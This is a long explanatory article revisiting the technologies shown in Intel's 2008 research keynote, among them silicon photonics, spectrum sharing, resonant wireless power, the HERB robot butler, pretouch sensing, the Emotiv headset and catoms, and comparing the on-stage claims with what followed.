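Intel built a 50-gigabit link with four such lasers in 2010 and began selling 100-gigabit transceivers in 2016. These connect equipment in data centres over distances too long for copper cables to work well. In 2024 Intel said it had shipped more than 32 million on-chip lasers, but by then it had handed its plug-in transceiver business to the manufacturer Jabil. That year it also demonstrated a prototype that sits beside a processor and carries 64 channels of 32 gigabits in each direction. This is about 2 terabits each way, twice what Koch proposed, though with more and slower channels. Nvidia has since brought optics into its network switches, but it keeps the lasers in separate modules. Inside a personal computer, the signals between chips still travel over copper.

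### A thousand radios for everyone

Rabaey predicted that in about ten years there would be 1,000 radios for every person on Earth, but the actual number has fallen far short. Cisco, which makes network equipment, estimated that the world had 18.4 billion networked devices in 2018, or 2.4 per person. Many devices contain several radios, since a phone has separate ones for calls, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but even five radios per device would make only 12 per person. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated the number of connected objects, excluding phones and computers, at about 21 billion for 2025, or under three per person. The most generous count would include the cheap tags that shops attach to clothes, which respond to a radio signal but have no battery. Manufacturers now ship around 50 billion of these a year, or about six per person.

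Rabaey had named limited spectrum, limited energy and incompatible standards as the obstacles. To address energy, he had brought a wireless sensor that ran on about 6 microwatts and could power itself from light. Rattner responded with the WISP, a battery-free sensor from Intel's Seattle lab, and boasted that his radio was smaller.

The WISP drew its power from an RFID reader, the device that reads those shop tags, so Rattner's phrase "from the environment" makes it sound more independent than it was. It converted the reader's radio waves into direct current, stored enough charge to start its processor, took a measurement, and replied by reflecting the reader's waves back in a pattern. It worked only within a few metres of a reader. The approach has since found commercial uses. In 2025 Walmart announced a plan to track pallets across its US stores with battery-free Bluetooth tags made by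 Wiliot.

Rabaey proposed "cognitive" radios to ease the shortage of spectrum. Governments usually assign each band of frequencies to one user, and much of the spectrum is unused at any given moment. A cognitive radio would listen for unused frequencies and switch to them. Less than three months after the keynote, the US regulator, the FCC, opened unused television channels to other devices. It first required those devices to listen for broadcasts, but in 2010 it let them rely on a database of free channels instead. Since 2020, American companies have also shared a band with naval radar. Coastal sensors detect the radar, and a central service moves other users out of its way. Spectrum sharing works, but the radios are much less intelligent than Rabaey had imagined.

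He also proposed that radios relay one another's messages. If the nearest tower failed, he said, everyone in the hall would lose their connection despite having a working radio in their pocket. Many smart-home devices now relay messages this way, and Apple uses strangers' iPhones to locate lost belongings. Phones still don't normally relay calls, perhaps because few people want to drain their battery for other people's calls.

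### Sending 60 watts through the air

Sample stood a transmitting coil on the stage, held a receiving coil with a light bulb about two feet away, and lit the bulb with about 60 watts. He gave the efficiency as 75%. Scientific American's *Intel gets into the wireless electricity game* gives the distance as three feet. *Intel Sees Fewer Power Cords in Your Future* describes both coils as two feet across, but Sample said the receiver was smaller, closer to the size of a laptop.

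An alternating current in one coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in any other coil it passes through. Electric toothbrushes charge like this, with the coils almost touching. At a distance, most of the field misses the second coil. Sample's coils were also resonators, in which energy oscillates at a natural frequency. If both coils have the same frequency, the small amounts of energy that reach the second coil in each cycle add up, and a useful amount of power crosses the gap before it is lost as heat in the coils. Intel compared this to a singer shattering a glass.

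Two quantities determine how well it can work. The coupling, k, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the magnetic field the coils share. The quality factor, Q, measures how slowly a resonator loses energy: it is 2π times the energy stored, divided by the energy lost in each cycle. With Q₁ for the transmitter and Q₂ for the receiver, the highest possible efficiency of the link is

(s − 1)/(s + 1), where s = √(1 + k²Q₁Q₂).

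*Hierarchical resonators for localized charging in room-scale magnetoquasistatic wireless power systems* (Sasatani, Sample and Kawahara, 2026) gives an equivalent formula, and *Two-coil Wireless Power Transfer System Configured in Series-Series Topology* (2020) has the same ratio in a limit on the power delivered. An efficiency of 75% requires an s of 7, which makes k²Q₁Q₂ 48 and k√(Q₁Q₂) about 6.9. If both resonators had a Q of 300, for example, a coupling of only 0.023 would be enough.

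| k√(Q₁Q₂) | Maximum efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2.1 | 40% |
| 6.9 | 75% |
| 20 | 90% |

*Wireless power transfer via strongly coupled magnetic resonances* (2007), by the MIT physicists whose work Intel was following, reported sending 60 watts over more than two metres at 40% efficiency. Intel sent the same power more efficiently, but over less than a third of the distance. Doubling the gap between coils like Sample's would cut the coupling coefficient k to roughly a sixth and the maximum efficiency from 75% to about 20%.

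Sample's link used inductive coupling between tuned coils, though he told the audience it was "not like inductive coupling" because its efficiency stayed constant for some distance before it dropped. He was right about the efficiency, but keeping it constant takes some engineering. When the coils come close together, their shared natural frequency splits in two, and a transmitter still running at the old frequency delivers less power. Sample, Meyer and Smith (2011), in *Analysis, Experimental Results, and Range Adaptation of Magnetically Coupled Resonators*, solved this by adjusting the frequency as the receiver moved, and kept the efficiency above 70% from 0 to 70 centimetres. According to Smith's lab at the University of Washington, the hardware finds the right frequency by measuring how much power reflects back to the transmitter.

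Smith was too reassuring about safety when he said, according to AFP, that "the human body is not affected by magnetic fields". A changing magnetic field induces electric fields in the body, which is why regulators limit exposure. Smith and Sample later co-wrote studies of those limits. Magnetic fields were still a sound choice, because at these frequencies they interact with tissue much less than microwaves do.

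### Why laptops still have cords

Rattner called wireless power something to look forward to "in the next four years", though he may have said 40, given the theme of the talk. An analyst told AFP that it would first eliminate chargers and eventually batteries. In 2009 Intel showed a link that delivered one or two watts over more than a metre. The Register (2009) reported Intel's claim that it had run a small laptop in the lab on 14 to 20 watts at one to two metres.

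Dell released a laptop with resonant charging in 2017. Xconomy's *Dell Wirelessly Charging PC Marks WiTricity's First Consumer Device* notes that the technology came from WiTricity, an MIT spinout. But the computer had to sit on a mat, and SiliconANGLE's *Dell Latitude 7285, world's first wirelessly charging laptop, goes on sale* (2017) put the price of the mat and a special keyboard at an extra $500. That was a lot to pay when the mat still needed its own cord.

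Phones went the same way, with almost no gap between the coils. The Wireless Power Consortium's *Qi2's Rapid Adoption Highlights Its Redefinition of Wireless Charging* (2026) describes chargers of up to 25 watts for phones and other small devices, with magnets to hold the device in place. These chargers get a high k by keeping the coils close and lined up, so they don't need to send power across a room. Many laptops need 60 watts or more, and a link like Sample's would draw 80 watts to deliver 60, wasting 20. USB-C has also made cords less of a nuisance, because one charger now works for most laptops and phones.

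Sample has kept working on wireless power. At Disney, his team built a room with walls that carry current and fill the room with a magnetic field. The University of Washington quotes an efficiency of 40% to 95% for small receivers almost anywhere inside. Very small receivers are still hard to power efficiently, because when coupling is weak, efficiency falls with at least the fourth power of the receiver's width. In their 2026 experiments, Sasatani and colleagues achieved an efficiency of only about 0.3% with a coil 15 millimetres across. Adding a larger coil nearby to pick up and concentrate the room's field raised this to more than 20% at best. Their complete system delivered half a watt from an input of 9 watts, enough for a sensor but not for a laptop.

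Smith's lab turned to implanted heart pumps, where wireless power is worth considerable trouble because a wire through the skin is dangerous. For laptops, the nearest prospect is a 50-watt version of the phone standard. Engineers were still testing prototypes in June 2026, and the Wireless Power Consortium expects to add the new high-power design to the standard in 2027, according to its *Global Technology Leaders Convene to Plan Qi2 Higher Power Standard Development* (2026).

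## What did Intel show in robots, brain headsets and shape-changing matter, and what came of it?

In the second half of the keynote, Rattner's guests showed two robots, a brain headset and some early parts for a material that could change shape. The headset went on sale, but it never let users control much by thought. The robot research moved to universities when Intel closed the labs behind it. Nobody has yet made shape-changing matter like the material in Rattner's video.

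### HERB, the robotic butler

HERB, short for Home Exploring Robotic Butler, was a mechanical arm on a Segway base. It drove on stage, picked two black plastic mugs off a pedestal, put them in its basket and drove off.

To find its way, HERB swept a laser around the room at ankle height and measured the distance to whatever the beam hit. Its software kept many estimates of the robot's position on a stored map and dropped those that fitted the measurements badly. A planning program then searched for a clear path to the pedestal.

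Srinivasa told the audience that the robot "has a model of a mug in its brain". *HERB* (Srinivasa, Ferguson and colleagues, 2009) describes a very simple model. The software assumed that every mug had a known height and a single colour, and stood upright against a plain background. Seen at an angle, a round rim looks like an ellipse, so the program searched the camera image for ellipses and then looked around each one for a handle. The team later replaced this with a method that could recognise patterned objects, such as juice bottles, in a cluttered scene.

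The robot also had to decide how to hold the mug. *The Robotic Busboy*, by Srinivasa, Ferguson and colleagues, describes the method used in an earlier version. The researchers computed hundreds of possible grips in advance, and the robot picked one that the arm could reach without hitting anything. The software planned the arm's movement by growing two branching sets of random motions, one from its current position and one from its goal, until the two sets connected. The fingers then closed until they met enough resistance. If they ended up in an unexpected position, the software treated the grip as failed, and the robot tried again.

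The demonstration needed human help, though Srinivasa called it "completely autonomous" on stage. The Segway stopped too far from the pedestal for the cameras and arm to work, so someone drove it a little closer with a joystick, as Srinivasa and colleagues admit in the 2009 paper. The event's staff had insisted on having the joystick. Once in position, HERB chose a mug, a grip and an arm movement by itself. People had decided on the task and the order of the steps, and most of the computing took place on machines elsewhere, connected by radio.

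The team's two papers report several public trials:

| Trial | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel open house, October 2007 | About 200 mugs loaded, about 20 failures | 51 seconds per mug, in a separate test |
| Research at Intel Day, June 2008 | More than 400 mugs loaded, 6 failures | 15 seconds per mug |
| Rattner's keynote, August 2008 | 2 mugs collected, with help from the joystick | About 3 minutes for the whole act |
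| Intel Pittsburgh open house, October 2008 | Known objects fetched in a kitchen, frequent trouble with doors | 45 seconds to open a door, 30 to pick up an object |

In the first two trials, the arm that loaded the mugs stayed in one place. By June the arm was fast and reliable, and the weak point at the keynote was the robot's driving. Doors were harder still, because the arm often moved in a direction that the handle could not. To locate the robot precisely in the kitchen, the team had to cover the room in checkerboard patterns, and reading them could take half a minute. The team eventually decided to accept an occasional failure instead. Visitors chose from a menu of objects that the robot already knew, which was much more limited than the "please clean this mess" request in Intel's press release.

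The June 2008 arm loaded more than 98% of the mugs, but the mugs were identical and stood on plain white pedestals. Newer robots increasingly use models that learn from many examples and accept instructions in ordinary language, so engineers no longer have to write a special program to find each kind of object.

Some robots still need human operators for some tasks, though. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

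The most successful robot discussed in this part of the keynote was a driverless car, which was not on stage. Ferguson had belonged to the Carnegie Mellon team whose car won the Urban Challenge, a 2007 race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. He told Rattner that the goal was a car that could take people to work or their children to soccer practice. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Researchers are still training HERB's successors to tidy kitchens.

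### A hand that senses objects before touching them

A robot's own hand often blocks the camera's view just before it grasps something. A touch sensor detects the object only after the finger has made contact and perhaps knocked it over. Smith's "electric-field pretouch" senses the object over the last few centimetres before contact.

The patent application *System and methods for robotic manipulation* explains how such a hand works. An alternating voltage on one electrode produces a weak electric field, which drives a tiny current in a second electrode. A nearby object changes that current in one of two ways:

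- If the object has a good electrical connection to the ground, as people and the things they hold usually do, it draws off some of the current and the reading falls.
- If the object has no such connection, it shortens the distance that the field has to cross through air, and the reading rises.

The range depends partly on how far apart the electrodes are. With a transmitter in the palm and a receiver in the fingertip, the hand can sense an object 10 to 15 centimetres away. Transmitters in the finger cover the last 6 centimetres and measure most finely at distances below 2 centimetres.

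Smith held out an apple, and the hand followed it without a camera. Each fingertip in the patent's design has a left and a right receiver, so an object off to one side produces unequal readings. In *Electric Field Servoing for robotic manipulation* (Wistort and Smith, 2008), a seven-jointed arm used the readings to correct its position until it lined up with the object. The fingers adjusted to the object's shape in a similar way before they closed.

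The arm also gave way when Smith pushed it, as if it contained springs. An ordinary industrial arm holds its position however hard somebody pushes. A simulated spring makes the motors push back with a force of

F = −k × x,

where x is the distance from the intended position and k is the stiffness. With a small k, a person can push the arm aside easily, and it returns when they let go.

The sensing method was already in use outside the lab, in a Honda car-seat sensor that Smith had helped invent. The sensor stops an airbag from inflating when it could do harm. After the keynote, Mayton, LeGrand and Smith (2010) used pretouch to pass objects between a robot and a person. The robot's hand could detect whether the person was also touching the object, which helps determine when to let go. The University of Washington lists another 2010 paper by the same three researchers, on a robot that finds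 a wall socket by its electric field and plugs itself in.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on what the object is made of. *Pretouch Sensing for Robotic Grasping* (Jiang, 2014), a thesis that Smith supervised, reports that electric-field pretouch works only on materials that conduct electricity or respond strongly to an electric field. An apple is an ideal prop because it is full of water, but an empty plastic cup would have been harder to sense.

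Jiang therefore built a sensor that works like a seashell held to the ear. A small cavity in the robot's finger amplifies some frequencies of background noise more than others, and those frequencies shift when an object comes close to the opening. The sensor reliably detected objects up to 5 millimetres away, including soft ones that a pressure sensor might crush. Together with a depth camera, it helped a robot grasp partly transparent objects 96% of the time.

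Commercial uses so far have been more about safety than grasping. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Smith co-wrote, lists Bosch, Fogale Robotics and MRK-Systeme among the companies that adopted capacitive sensing, the broader family that includes Smith's method. Electrodes on the outside of a robot's arm can detect an approaching person about 30 centimetres away, in time to slow it down. People are easy to detect because they are large and conduct electricity well, so the method's weakness with plastic matters less.

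Grasping with electric fields is still a research topic. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Electrical Capacitance Tomography Approach for Robotic Proximity Servoing*, cite Smith's 2007 work as an early example. They replace his simple comparisons with a neural network that reads 28 pairs of electrodes in a gripper. In their tests, the gripper had to turn to 90 degrees before it touched an object. It reached that angle with metal and plastic, but stopped at about 80 degrees with wood and 81 with glass.

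### The Emotiv headset

Rattner asked whether Emotiv's headset was "directly coupling" Zack's "brain activity into this computer", and Le said it was. That was only partly true, because the demonstration used signals from the face as well as the brain.

When many brain cells are active together, they produce voltage changes that electrodes on the scalp can pick up. The skull weakens and blurs these signals, which measure only tens of millionths of a volt at the skin. Facial muscles lie just under the skin, so their electrical signals can be ten or more times stronger. Electrodes on the head record both, so a game can use a frown as a command, although brain researchers treat the muscle signal as interference.

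Zack first scared away some spirits by making a frightening face. This worked at once, and Le pointed out that Zack had not needed to learn anything. The colour of the sky was supposed to reflect his mood, but the audience had no way to check this. He then lifted a rock by thinking about lifting it, but failed to lift the bridge, which required holding the same thought for longer.

The bridge was harder because the software had to keep recognising the thought for several seconds in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that it recognises the thought correctly in 90% of one-second intervals, and that errors in different seconds are independent. It will then get through ten seconds in a row only 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A real game can allow brief lapses, but Zack also had to keep thinking about a bridge while Rattner told him to focus.

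Even the rock was weak evidence of mind control. People often tense their forehead or jaw when they concentrate, and the software might have learned to recognise the tension. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure muscle activity separately and check that the command still worked when those muscles were relaxed.

Intel advertised Emotiv's headset as having 16 sensors and more than 30 "detections", which included facial expressions and emotions as well as thoughts. The headset that Emotiv sold had 16 contacts, two of which served as references, leaving 14 channels of data. It offered 13 mental commands, and a player could use up to four at a time after training the software on each. Rattner had suggested the headset as a Christmas present for 2008, but it did not go on sale until the end of 2009, at $299.

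Independent researchers found that the Emotiv EPOC headset recorded brain signals, though not as well as laboratory equipment. In *Validation of the Emotiv EPOC EEG gaming system for measuring research quality auditory ERPs* (2013), Badcock and colleagues played sounds to volunteers who wore the headset and a research system together. After the responses to many sounds were averaged, the two systems gave similar results for most of the brain responses measured. In *Performance of the Emotiv Epoc headset for P300-based applications* (2013), Duvinage and colleagues tested the headset on a task in which a computer works out which item a person is paying attention to. They found it significantly worse than a medical system and recommended it only for uses where mistakes matter little, such as games. Neither group tested whether a player could use the headset to lift a bridge in a game.

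Rattner joked that "you really have to want to share your thoughts with the world" to wear Emotiv's headset. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its later headsets and objected to the company keeping his recordings.

Electrodes inside the skull work much better because they can record individual brain cells. In 2024, Neuralink's first patient moved a cursor at about 8 bits per second, or 480 bits a minute, which is twelve times the 2006 rate that Nordmann quoted. The same year, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant let a man with the paralysing disease ALS produce sentences by trying to speak, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and about 97% of the words correct. Stanford researchers showed in 2025 that an implant could also decode some sentences that people only imagined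 saying, with an accuracy of up to 74%.

These systems require brain surgery, and their users are mostly people who cannot speak or move normally. Neuralink reported 21 participants in its trials in early 2026. Rattner had introduced Le by asking how people could communicate with machines at billions of bits per second, which is more than a hundred million times faster than 8 bits per second.

For healthy people, deliberately reading muscle signals has been the more practical approach. In 2025 Meta began selling smart glasses with a wristband that detects electrical signals from the muscles that move the fingers. The wearer can select something with a slight pinch, which is closer to Zack making a scary face than to his attempt to lift a bridge.

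### Catoms and programmable matter

Campbell wanted to build objects out of millions of tiny robots called catoms, which would roll over one another to form new shapes. The "c" comes from claytronics, Carnegie Mellon's name for the project. Campbell brought hardware, or pictures of it, from three stages of the work, but none of the hardware could change shape.

The oldest were cylinders with a processor, memory and a ring of electromagnets around the outside. Two cylinders could roll around each other on a flat surface by switching their magnets on and off in turn. Campbell had chosen cylinders because they are a slice through the spheres he wanted.

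He showed a picture of the next stage, tubes 1 millimetre in diameter and 10 millimetres long that moved by electric fields. They did not yet carry their own control circuits, but he hoped to have one that did by the autumn. Finally, he showed tiny hemispheres of glass (silicon dioxide), which he said nobody had shown in public before. Intel had made them in Jerusalem with photolithography, which uses light to print patterns on chips. They were less than half as thick as a dime and had no processor or means of moving.

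Rattner asked what happens to the magnets when the units get smaller. Campbell answered that he would have to switch to electric fields, without explaining why. The reason is that different forces shrink at different rates. Assume that the current through each square millimetre of wire stays the same, and so does the strength of the electric field between neighbouring units. If every length shrinks tenfold, then:

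| Quantity | Proportional to | After shrinking tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Length³ | 1,000 times smaller |
| Force between electromagnets | Length⁴ | 10,000 times smaller |
| Force from electric fields | Length² | 100 times smaller |

Relative to the weight they have to move, the magnets become ten times weaker and the electric fields ten times stronger. Small coils lose heat more easily, so they can carry somewhat more current, which strengthens the magnets a little, but electric fields still work better at small sizes.

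Campbell's main example was a phone made of 2 million catoms, each 200 micrometres wide, that could grow into a device with a keyboard and a screen. He said the larger shape would have a 720p display. Such a display has 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels. With one catom for each pixel, it would measure

1,280 × 0.2 mm = 256 mm by 720 × 0.2 mm = 144 mm,

about the size of a small laptop's screen. That uses less than half of the catoms, so the count is plausible. It would even leave enough for a keyboard of the same size, as long as both were only one catom thick. But the result would be a fifth of a millimetre thick, roughly like two sheets of paper, and would have to stay stiff while somebody typed on it. Packed together in a simple grid, the same 2 million catoms would fill only 16 cubic centimetres, less than a matchbox. Campbell had enough catoms for the picture but very few for the structure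 behind it.

He also said that in his four years on the project, his estimate of how long it would take had gone "from 50 years down to a couple more years". Rattner replied, "Ah, that's the exponential". But a falling estimate only reflects a researcher's confidence, and this estimate was badly wrong.

Eighteen years later, the closest demonstrations each achieve a different part of the idea. In 2014, Harvard researchers had 1,024 small robots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. The robots were about 3 centimetres wide, moved only on a flat table and took around 12 hours to form a shape. In France, researchers at the FEMTO-ST institute have continued to develop catoms a few millimetres across and software to coordinate them.

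Size proved the easier problem. In December 2025, teams at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan presented robots about 200 by 300 micrometres and 50 thick, almost exactly as wide as the catoms in Campbell's example. Each has a computer, a temperature sensor and solar cells, and uses an electric field to move. Campbell was right that there would be "tons of room" for transistors at this scale. But these robots swim in liquid and do not hold on to one another or support any weight. The catoms in a phone would need to do both in the open air, and each would also need power and instructions about where to go.

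### Intel's university labs

Intel opened its small university-linked labs in 2001 so that its researchers could work alongside academics and students. In April 2011, *Death of Intel Labs and what it means* (Welsh, 2011) reported that Intel was closing its labs in Seattle, Pittsburgh and Berkeley. Intel told the researchers to find new jobs, although some moved to the research centres it was starting to sponsor at nearby universities. Its main research organisation stayed open.

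Intel kept funding university research but changed how it paid for it. University of Washington's *Intel Spreads Its University Research Bets* (2011) relays the New York Times's report that Intel would spend $100 million over five years on university projects, each with about four Intel researchers plus academics from several institutions. Intel put $30 million of this into two centres at Carnegie Mellon, one for cloud computing and one for embedded computing (computers built into other devices). It chose the University of Washington for a centre on pervasive computing, with early projects on health, managing tasks and coordinating family life.

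These subjects are closer to Intel's business than a robotic butler or a phone that turns into a bracelet. MIT Technology Review's *Is the Death of Intel Research a Harbinger of Doom* regretted the change, arguing that the small labs had let researchers explore ideas further from Intel's business, while the rest of Intel's research stayed within "spitting distance" of the company's profits.

Both robot projects survived the closures because they already had strong links to universities. Smith continued his pretouch work at the University of Washington. HERB had been a joint project with Carnegie Mellon from the start, and ASME's *Robotic Butler May Help Humanity* reports that Srinivasa later took the work to the University of Washington too, where its aims included feeding people with disabilities.

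Smith told the forum that the most important next step for his sensing hand was to connect it with HERB. By 2022 he and Srinivasa were professors in the same department, and they jointly supervised the thesis *Sensing and Actuation Technologies for Dexterous Manipulation in Constrained Environments* (Lancaster, 2022), which starts from the problem that robots still have difficulty handling objects.
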